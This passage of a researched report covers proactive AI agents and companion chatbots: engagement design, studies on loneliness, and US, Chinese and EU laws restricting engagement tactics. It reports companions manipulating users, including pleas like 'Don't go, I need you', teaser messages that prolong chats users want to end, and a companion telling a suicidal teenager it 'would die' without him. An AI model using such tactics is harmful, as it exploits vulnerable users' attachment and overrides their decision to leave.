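Suppose m is 1% and the future help is worth 300 minutes, so mL is 3 minutes. The threshold in the original example then rises from 20% to 5/13, or about 38%. An agent should therefore be more careful when its future help is likely to be worth more.

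Requests for approval can also lose their effect when an agent asks before every action, because they protect the user only if the user reads them. Someone who approves thirty harmless calendar entries in a week may approve the thirty-first request without noticing that it is a purchase. Oh and colleagues found that people would rather be asked too often than have an agent act without permission, but their participants read only a few questions each. An agent that asks about payments and messages to other people, but makes reversible changes on its own, would probably leave the user more attention for the decisions that matter.

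Fresh wording may delay the decline in clicks. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) reports that click rates for notifications written from templates typically fall by 15% to 25% over 30 days. In one system it cites, engagement after four weeks was 18% higher with messages written by a language model than with templates. Higher engagement helps a user who would otherwise have missed something important, but it helps the sender just as much when the message is useless to the user.

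*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) lists several controls that go beyond app permissions, namely interruption budgets, permission ladders and "why now" explanations. A budget might allow an agent three unprompted messages a day, so that it has to save them for things that matter. A permission ladder would let a user move an agent from suggesting to acting, one kind of task at a time. With a "why now" explanation on the Signal reminder, the employee could have learned that Muse had read a notification on her phone. She would probably still have been angry, but she would have known which permission to withdraw.

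The workshop also concluded that engagement alone is a poor measure of success for such agents. A user might rarely open a good agent. For example, it might move an appointment and send a one-line confirmation that needs no reply.

### An agent with a friendly face

Muse presents itself as more than a tool. It has a smiling, fuzzy mascot named Jolly, and its "BTW" is how a friend might bring up news. LookOut also had an animated character, but it disappeared when the user had no work for it. Muse can write about someone's fishing, bank account and sister in the same week, covering more of that person's life than many companions do.

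A friendly manner may do little to help an agent with its task. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth did not make a chatbot seem more helpful, but users could mistake the warmth for memory. Users of a friendly agent could likewise overestimate how well it knows them and check its work less carefully.

Liking an agent can also be mistaken for relying on it. Oh and colleagues asked participants to consider five things when rating trust, including personal attachment to the agent. That may be realistic, since people do trust assistants they like. But an agent could then gain trust by becoming more likeable, without its bookings becoming any more reliable.

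Fondness for an agent might make users more patient with its mistakes, or make an intrusive message feel more like a betrayal. No published trial has compared Muse with and without Jolly. Meta's earlier chatbots, which played characters, had to stop messaging a user after one message went unanswered. The same limit would suit an agent's small talk but not its warnings, because a user who ignores "How was the fishing?" may still want to know that the bank has blocked their card. To apply the limit this way, Meta would have to separate messages that serve a task from those meant to bring the user back. The public figures for Muse are downloads and daily returns, which don't distinguish between the two kinds of message.

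## The dispute over designing companions for emotional engagement

Researchers, campaigners and AI companies disagree about how much emotional attachment a chatbot should encourage. *AI Companions* (Hancock, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was one of the first attempts to bring all three groups together. Stanford University's Tech Impact and Policy Center published it on 15 September 2026. The report leaves open whether companions do more good than harm, but takes a clearer position on how companies should design them.

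### What the Stanford group agreed on

The report came out of a workshop that Stanford held in November 2025 with Anthropic, which makes Claude. Participants came from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI, from research institutions such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and RAND, and from civil society groups such as Common Sense Media. Character.AI is the only specialist companion company that Stanford names. Two of the report's seven authors work for Anthropic, and the other five had written a study of Character.AI users that the report draws on.

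The discussions centred on the idea that a companion should help people practise for human relationships rather than replace them. A shy student, for instance, might rehearse a lunch invitation with a companion before asking a classmate.

An experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* gives some support to the idea that talking to an AI can be practice for talking to people. Researchers asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the other half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had practised were more likely to have the real conversation. But this kind of rehearsal has an obvious end, unlike nightly conversations with a companion. To tell whether a companion was helping a user practise for human contact or replacing it, a company would need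 to know whether the user later spent time with other people, which means asking about or monitoring the rest of the user's life.

The paper also describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", because people also use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for it. Safeguards that covered only apps like Replika would miss those users.

The report recommends that companies build safeguards, resist the incentive to maximise engagement, and give academics access to real-world data. It also recommends that academics follow users over long periods and develop shared benchmarks, and that policymakers set standards for liability and for checking users' ages. The report favours having a phone or computer confirm a user's age once over having every app check it separately, but acknowledges that no trusted third party yet exists to make this work at scale.

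Participants disagreed about decisions that a companion's designers have to make: how far companies should restrict erotic role-play between adults and companions, how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and when protecting an adult becomes paternalism.

### The critics' case

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that has long campaigned against the "attention economy" of social media, thinks companion AI has created an "attachment economy". Its *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) argues that social media companies made money from people's focus and that AI companies now make money from people's capacity to form bonds.

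Zak Stein, a researcher who appeared on the centre's podcast, makes the fullest version of this argument. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, Stein believes that headlines about "AI psychosis" distract from a more common problem. He argues that many people who never become ill enough for a diagnosis are coming to prefer intimacy with machines to intimacy with humans. Stein considers a product that captures attachments more dangerous than one that captures attention, because attachments shape who people are. He compares giving up a companion to leaving a bad relationship, and giving up social media to giving up a drug.

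Stein recommends keeping AI narrow, so that a maths tutor teaches maths and doesn't give life advice. He would also make AI less engaging than real people, leave praise to humans, and build therapy tools around structured exercises instead of simulated affection. Companies might lose less by making AI boring than it seems, since participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues grew to like the cold models more, though not as much as the warm ones.

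Stein has analysed dozens of cases of psychological harm and read transcripts of the conversations. Cases like these can show that particular people were seriously harmed, but not that millions are losing the ability to bond. His suggestion that chatbots disrupt the brain's "mirror neurons" is a hypothesis. The centre also overstates its case when it writes that a companion will never push back, since some of the companions described in Chen and Hiniker's interviews sulked, belittled their users or blocked them.

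Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, put more of the blame on business models. They adapt the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but makes it harder to reach. In their account, a lonely person turns to an app for connection, and the developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness the app claims to solve. They call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

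Muldoon and Parke think users' attachment to companions harms them in several ways. Constant affirmation leads some users to depend on the app to manage their emotions. The developer can change the character at any time, and only the user can get hurt. Easy conversation with a machine may also leave people less willing to put up with the demands of human friends. Many companions are presented as women who are always available and need nothing in return, and Muldoon and Parke worry that users will expect the same of human partners.

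Muldoon and Parke's article is theoretical, and they accept that these dynamics don't affect every user and that a company can make money by providing something people value. The conflict of interest would probably grow if companions relied more on advertising. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions, and that social media-style advertising could increase this fivefold.

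They exclude general assistants from the argument because the companies that make them have different financial incentives. The Stanford paper includes them because a user can form the same kind of relationship with an assistant as with a companion. The choice affects what a reformer would try to change. If the incentive is the main problem, a company that sells finished work needs less scrutiny, but if it is the relationship, how the company makes money matters less.

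### The case for companions

Companion companies openly sell emotional attachment. Replika has marketed itself as "the AI companion who cares" and Nomi as "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". Their makers argue that this attachment is good for people. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told The Verge that companions can make people happier and "help you connect with other people in your life, build new connections", as AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) reports. This is close to the aim the Stanford group endorsed, so Kuyda and the critics disagree mainly about whether a product marketed as caring can achieve it.

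Another defence is that companions serve an unmet demand. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that physical connections are better when people can have them, but that "people just don't have as much connection as they want". On this view, critics should compare an evening with an AI companion to an evening alone, not to an evening with friends. Muldoon and Parke agree that the need is real, but they attribute it partly to cuts in mental health services and community life, and object to companies treating it as a market. That may be a good argument for funding community centres, but it offers little help to people who are lonely now.

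Defenders also appeal to adults' freedom to choose. Stanford University (2025) reports that Nomi's makers have declined to add stricter controls, citing censorship. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, takes a more moderate position on children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" and favors parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms over blanket bans.

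The appeal to choice is strongest when an adult decides to start using a companion. It is weaker when that adult has decided to stop and the companion begs them to stay, because the product then works against that choice.

Anthropic has tried to describe a kind of engagement that would avoid this conflict. In January 2026 it published a constitution to guide Claude's training, which states that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friendship improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but it should also care whether that person has other sources of support. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

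The test works well for someone who wants Claude to write code and doesn't want to learn how. It is harder to apply to someone who talks to Claude every night instead of seeing friends, because the attachment may affect what they endorse. The constitution also describes what Anthropic wants, which is not evidence of how Claude behaves or how users respond. Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had formed romantic relationships with general assistants, including Claude.

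### Three claims that people often merge

Much of this argument conflates three claims: that companions harm users, that they hold users against their wishes, and that they lose users' trust. Each can be true without the others. A man might trust his companion completely, enjoy every conversation and gradually stop seeing his friends. The companion would have harmed him without losing his trust or keeping him from leaving. A teaser might keep a woman in a chat she meant to end without doing her any lasting harm. Someone else might catch a companion inventing a memory, stop trusting it and delete the app, unharmed.

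Julian De Freitas, whose research supports both sides, led the Harvard farewell experiments and co-wrote the paper that gives defenders some of their best evidence.

### Relief from loneliness after a conversation

In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not relieve it. Researchers in such experiments assign participants to activities at random. With enough participants, the groups should start out equally lonely, so a difference at the end is probably due to the activity. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that De Freitas has nevertheless cautioned developers to take particular care with chatbots for older people and young men, and has said that such chatbots may need regulation.

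In a later experiment with results less favorable to chatbots, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen student, or to write in a journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science, loneliness fell most among those who interacted with another student, and the chatbot did no better than journaling.

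The two results may differ because the experiments used different chatbots, people and lengths of time. The comparison also matters, since a companion looks more effective next to a video than next to a journal, which also lets people put their feelings into words. If a journal works equally well, some of the relief may come from expressing the feeling, and a companion could provide that relief without claiming to have a soul.

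Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia who worked on the student experiment, compares chatbots to potato chips. Someone who is starving should eat them, she says, but chips shouldn't replace better food. She accepts the defenders' point about unmet demand, but her comparison doesn't resolve the critics' main worry about what happens after months of use.

### Loneliness over weeks and months

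In an often-cited trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 adults used ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. AI Frontiers reports that the heaviest users were lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more signs of emotional dependence. The top tenth of users by time spent were more than twice as likely as the bottom tenth to seek emotional support from ChatGPT, and almost three times as likely to feel distress if it was unavailable.

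The researchers randomly assigned the mode of conversation, so the trial can show how the effects of voice and text compare. At low to moderate use, people with voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. The amount of use was not randomised. Participants decided how far to go beyond five minutes, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Cathy Fang of MIT, the study's lead author, said follow-up research would have to establish which way the effect runs. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

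*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, August 2026) looks at people who had chosen a companion app. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages. (Stanford's news article gives 244 donors, a figure from an earlier version.) Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

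People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being. Among people with similar intensity of use, however, those who used it for companionship reported lower well-being. The researchers identified use for companionship in three ways. In the table, a negative number in the middle column means companionship was associated with lower well-being, and a negative number in the last column means this association was stronger among intensive users.

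| How the researchers identified companionship | Link with well-being (95% confidence interval) | Change in the link with more intensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose chosen in the survey | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | −0.31 (−0.56 to −0.06) |
| User's description of the relationship | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
| Share of companionship in donated chats | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) | −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.05) |

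All three measures support the basic link, but only the first supports the claim that intensive use makes it worse, because the other two intervals in the last column include zero.

Being single had almost the same link with well-being (−0.47) as choosing companionship as the main purpose. The estimate for companionship also depends on which differences between users the model includes. It was −0.22, with an interval that barely excluded zero, in a model that included the size of people's offline social networks but not how intensively they used the app.

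People with few friends were more likely to seek companionship from Character.AI, which is consistent with the argument from unmet demand. But using it for companionship did not weaken the link between a small social network and low well-being. This is evidence against the idea, which defenders might hope is true, that companions make up for a lack of friends. It is not proof, because the study lacks data on how these users felt before they started.

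Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companionship may have lowered well-being or that unhappy people may have sought companionship, but they can't tell which because they surveyed people only once. Two accounts of the study make claims that the survey can't support. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, says that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, goes further and describes chatbot use that "has directly led to psychological harm".

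Following the same people over time helps show whether companion chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. At any one time, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking advice on life decisions as well as company.

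People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and increased use tended to precede greater isolation in the next survey. But isolation was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that this was to be expected, because the broader measure captures a more stable part of how people see themselves.

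Knowing which change came first helps separate cause from effect, but something else could still have driven both. Someone whose friends were slowly drifting away might talk to a chatbot more in May and feel more isolated in September, even if the chatbot had no influence. The researchers accounted for some major events, such as moves and break-ups. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that only 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

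A study of Replika users tried another way of approximating an experiment, by examining changes in what users posted on Reddit. The researchers also interviewed 18 users. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the effects were mixed and depended heavily on context, and one of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, concluded that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

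Research still lacks a long trial that randomly gives some people a companion and others none. Kirk and colleagues' trial came closest, but it compared warmer models with colder ones, so it can't show the effect of having a companion rather than none. Researchers could recruit people who already want a companion, give half of them access at once and the rest after six months, and compare the two groups' loneliness and friendships during those six months. This would be fairer than denying anyone a companion for good.

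Until someone runs such a trial, the best-supported conclusion is that a conversation can relieve loneliness for a while and that some heavy or companionship-seeking users are doing badly for reasons nobody has established. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, similarly finds little evidence that design features such as flattery and techniques that prolong conversations cause emotional harm across the population, but growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with such harm.

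### Can a companion hold someone who wants to leave?

Critics who say companions hold people against their wishes often call them addictive. The 2026 review of 12 studies that Dolan described found too little evidence of either a distinct behavioural addiction or attachment in the full psychological sense. This is a problem for the claim of addiction and for Stein, who proposes attachment instead.

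Critics can reply that the lack of proof in 12 studies is partly due to how new the research is. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues reviewed research on problematic AI use and found that studies had multiplied without a common framework. If one questionnaire counts frequent use as a symptom and another measures failed attempts to stop, it is hard to combine their results into proof.

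Critics can also point to people who say they have lost control. Neuroscience News reports that researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts by users who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, or said that it was damaging their work, studies or relationships. The posts aren't clinical diagnoses. They show that some people want to stop and find it hard, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers chose posts that mentioned addiction.

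The critics' best reply may be that their case doesn't depend on showing addiction. The randomised Harvard farewell experiments showed that a chatbot's reply can keep people in a chat even as they repeat that they want to leave. Being kept for a minute by an unfamiliar chatbot is a much smaller problem than addiction, but it is better documented.

Months of attachment might make it harder for people to pull away. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that some companions make users feel protective towards them, and treats the resulting harm as a hypothesis for others to test. The woman on Maoxiang who felt responsible for her companion's loneliness fits this description. Researchers could start by asking users whether they want to spend less time with a companion, then checking a month later whether they have managed it. This measure would count a user who kept failing to cut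 down to 20 minutes a day as having trouble pulling away, but not one who was happy to talk for two hours.

### Trust can be low while use is high

Evidence on trust is thinner than on loneliness. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion, and that about half of them were regular users. Yet only one in four young people trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit".

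Many young people evidently use companions despite having little trust in them. The survey can't show whether they lost trust in companions or never had much, because it has no earlier figure for comparison. To show that requests for attention reduce trust, a company or researcher would have to vary the requests at random and measure trust before and after.

Whether users trust the character or the company also matters. According to Muldoon and Parke, when Replika's maker, Luka, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of Reddit forums about the app felt they had to post suicide prevention information. These users had reason to stop trusting Luka even while they remained devoted to the character it had altered. Privacy can also separate the two kinds of trust, because users confide in the character but the company holds the data. The Mozilla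 Foundation reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and ranked them among the worst categories of products it had ever reviewed for privacy.

Falling trust could protect people, though critics sometimes treat it as one more harm. In Zhang and colleagues' study, users who named companionship as their main purpose tended to have lower well-being the more they disclosed to their chatbots. Of the conversations the researchers classed as highly disclosive, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone who doubted the chatbot might have told it less, or told a doctor or a friend instead. If they had nobody else to tell, doubt could have left them without any support.

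## Laws on how companion chatbots may hold users

By June 2026, eleven US states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025 (Manatt, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*), and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Both mainly require companies to disclose that a companion is software and to respond when a user mentions suicide, and neither restricts what a companion may say to keep someone from leaving.

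Several newer laws restrict how companion chatbots may keep users engaged, but they were not yet in force in December 2026. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York's governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 that also takes effect on 1 January. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, imposes its main duties from 1 July 2027. The restrictions on engagement in the Washington, New York and California laws protect people under 18.

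### Which chatbots count as companions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as simple voice assistants and video-game characters that discuss only the game. SB 1119 uses the same definition.

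The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) instead covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might therefore escape the law by making its chatbot wait for the user to bring up feelings, though this would make no difference in California. The New York law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

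Washington's definition resembles California's but doesn't mention social needs. A customer-service or productivity bot loses its exemption if it both sustains a relationship and tends to provoke emotional responses. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that the law could apply to companies that use a chatty bot to build brand loyalty.

New York's law goes furthest. The State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. A customer-service bot is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so an airline's bot that can also discuss a passenger's divorce would be covered.

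| Law | Replika | ChatGPT | Customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Covered | Probably covered | Exempt if used only for that purpose |
| New York, 2025 | Covered | Unclear | Exempt if used solely for that purpose |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Covered | Probably covered | Exempt unless it builds an emotional relationship |
| New York, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Exempt if it can't discuss anything else |

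ChatGPT is hard to classify under these laws. OpenAI could argue in New York that it designed and marketed ChatGPT mainly for getting things done. That argument is weaker in California, where the exemption is for bots used *only* for work and similar purposes. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it unless one of the exemptions applies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), a July analysis for legislators voting on the California bill, called it essential to include general-purpose models because people form intense attachments to them too. The Stanford group later took a similar view.

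### Disclosures and breaks

New York's 2025 law requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), the notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. But if the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

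An average active user of Character.AI spends about two hours a day on it, and so could go a whole year without seeing a reminder that appears only after three hours. Washington will use the same three-hour interval for adults and a one-hour interval for minors.

SB 1119 sets time limits for children instead of relying on break reminders. By default, a child will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companions, and only a parent can change these settings. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that it also deletes SB 243's duties towards minors. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion does too, SB 243's break reminders will end six months before the new limits begin.

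### Rewards, pleas and messages between conversations

The July 2025 version of SB 243 went much further than the final one. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging more engagement, usage or responses. Slot machines also use unpredictable rewards to keep people playing. The Assembly committee thought the clause would cover unsolicited "I miss you" messages sent to guilt inactive users into coming back. The clause would have protected adults as well as children.

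The clause was also so broad that a companion might have breached it by asking "How was your day?", since the question encourages a response. The legislature dropped the clause before the bill passed, along with outside audits and the regular reminders for adults. The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots* reports that supporters called the result a compromise. According to a later California Legislature analysis, the bill lost some of its support because of these changes. The Assembly then passed it by 59 votes to 1.

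The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), in the version the state House passed, requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, and it lists specific practices. The table compares its main rules for minors with those in the newer New York and California laws.

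| Practice | Washington | New York, 2026 | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Notice at the start and every hour | No suggestion that the companion is human or feels human emotions | Regular notices in language suited to a child |
| Breaks | No statements designed to discourage them | No specific rule | No discouraging them; time limits by default |
| Pleas against leaving | No simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave | No emotional appeals at any time | No claims to feel emotion |
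| Messages urging a return | No prompts to return for emotional support or companionship | No specific rule beyond the ban on emotional appeals | Push notifications off by default; no suggesting that the child needs to return often |
| Rewards for time spent | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Dependence | No outputs designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance | No encouragement to self-isolate | No encouraging reliance for emotional support |

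California's rule on notifications is less precise than Washington's but easier to enforce. A regulator in Washington would have to show that a message prompted the child to return for companionship. "I miss you" clearly does this, but "Your daily coins are waiting" may not. In California, a child would get neither notification unless a parent allowed them.

None of the three laws specifically bans rewarding users with streaks or in-app currency for opening a companion each day. Washington and California come closest by restricting requests for purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship. A character that told a 14-year-old to buy it a gift or lose its affection would probably violate those restrictions, but a shop that sold gifts to raise the user's intimacy score might not.

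### Rules on dependence outside the states

China has proposed regulating what companion chatbots are designed to achieve as well as what they say. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. The draft would bar companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their minds or induce dependence. Services would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions would also have to be easy to exit and stop when the user asks to leave. These provisions also protect adults, though the final wording may differ.

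The draft's definition is based on simulated personality and emotional interaction, so it would cover Replika but not a plain customer-service bot. Whether it would cover ChatGPT depends on how a regulator viewed ChatGPT's more personal conversations.

A ban on a design goal covers tactics that lawmakers didn't think to list, but it is hard to enforce because a company that sends nightly messages can describe its goal as retention or support. A regulator would need internal evidence, such as which results the company rewarded its staff or models for improving.

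US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The bill had not become law by late October 2026, when *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that delays a user's goodbye by a minute would probably not meet that test. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents consent. The European Commission has consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative and addictive design more broadly.

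### The federal inquiry and the Character.AI settlements

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought the kind of internal evidence needed to enforce a ban on design goals. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies made money from user engagement, developed and approved characters, tested for harm before and after release, and used personal information from conversations. It also asked what they told users and parents about the risks.

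Companies' answers to the FTC's question about engagement could fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence. They may have records showing how a change to a character affected session length, subscriptions and complaints, effects that outsiders can only guess at. The FTC's orders are not evidence of wrongdoing, because it issued them under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

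Lawsuits could also have made internal records public. Google and Character.AI agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle two cases over teenagers' deaths by suicide, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). The settlements, whose terms are sealed, concern Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado.

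The settlements ended the families' claims without a trial, so no court decided whether Character.AI's design caused either death or whether features that prolonged use made the product defective. A settlement is not an admission of fault, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, but it doesn't clear the company either.

The published messages show how hard it would have been for a jury to decide the question of cause. When Setzer told his companion that he was thinking about suicide, it replied that it wouldn't let him hurt himself or leave it, and that it "would die" if it lost him. This was both an objection to suicide and a plea for attachment. The jury would have had to consider it alongside months of other conversations and everything else happening in his life.

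Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The states relied on general consumer protection laws, which apply whether or not a chatbot meets a statute's definition of a companion.

### Objections to the laws

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that SB 243's ban on encouraging engagement would violate free speech. In a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), it said the clause would face strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show a compelling reason for restricting speech and to restrict no more than necessary. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could experience. The evidence on addiction is thin, so the objection is strong where the ban applies to adults.

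Legislators can answer free-speech objections by limiting their laws to protecting children, as the newer state laws largely do. They can also argue that a chatbot's "I need you" is a false statement made to sell a product, since US law gives misleading commercial speech little protection. For that argument to succeed, courts would have to accept that a character's lines are commercial speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case declined, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The case settled before a higher court could review that decision.

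Businesses object that the definitions are vague. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a user's social needs, and whether one that recalls earlier questions sustains a relationship. The Assembly committee replied that social needs means belonging, the kind that friends, partners and family provide, so a mock interview would not normally count. That answer helps with easy cases, but the law refers to what a chatbot is *capable* of, and the same model that conducts a mock interview can also comfort someone.

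The objection is stronger against New York's 2026 law. It bars chatbots from giving minors "personal opinions", flattering them, or using personal information the minors shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a boy tells a homework chatbot on Monday that he has dyslexia, the chatbot may have to ignore this on Tuesday. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that such wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State said the bill would effectively ban minors from essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

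New York's attorney general can write regulations to clarify these terms, and only that office can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. SB 243 lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. TechNet complained that this exposes companies to lawsuits over trivial glitches, such as a reminder that fails to appear on time.

TechNet also complained that reminders tell users of general assistants what they already know. If Sara Megan Kay is right, many companion users know it too. The committee answered that the bill was about emotional entanglement as well as deception. Emotional entanglement is a good reason to regulate companions, but it does little to justify reminders, because users can remain entangled despite what they know, as the woman on Maoxiang did.

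Reminders are easier to justify for children and for adults who have lost track of what is real. The committee's analysis describes a Belgian man who came to believe that his chatbot was a real person before he died by suicide. A reminder can also give someone a natural point to stop. The annual reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027 won't show whether people do stop, because they will cover crisis referrals and suicide protocols but not breaks.

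### "Don't go, I need you"

As of December 2026, neither New York's companion law nor California's SB 243 forbids a companion chatbot from telling an adult who has just said goodnight that it needs them. In New York, the chatbot could send that message moments after a notice that it is not human. From January 2027, Washington's law will require reasonable measures against outputs that conflict with such a notice, but it won't clearly forbid the message either. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot that says it needs someone is claiming to be more than software, but a program can claim to have needs without claiming to be human.

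Rules written for children may also give adults some protection. Under New York's 2026 law, a company may offer the restricted features only to users it has checked are adults. It can't rely on a user's word alone unless state regulations allow it. SB 1119 lets companies choose between determining users' ages and giving everyone most of the protections meant for children. A company that doesn't want to check ages may therefore have to stop its companions from pleading with any user.

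If the user is 13 and the company knows her age, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the companion is AI and to remind her to take breaks, but the companion's plea for her to stay is still allowed in December 2026. From 1 January 2027, Washington's rule against simulated loneliness or abandonment will apply to the plea because she has said she wants to leave. The rule might not apply if the companion wrote "I need you" mid-conversation. New York's ban on emotional appeals will cover both cases. From July, California will require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent the plea, because it claims an emotion and discourages her from taking a break.

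These protections depend partly on the company knowing that she is 13. In Washington, if she has entered an adult's date of birth in a general-use app, the company may owe her only the protections it owes an adult. If the companion is in a toy marketed to children, the rule applies whether or not the company knows her age.

A company could also replace the plea with a teaser such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," which expresses no loneliness and claims no emotion. Washington's law might still cover the teaser because its list is not exhaustive, and California might treat it as discouraging a break, but either violation would be harder to prove. In the Harvard experiment, a similar teaser kept adults in the chat more than twice as long as the plea did.
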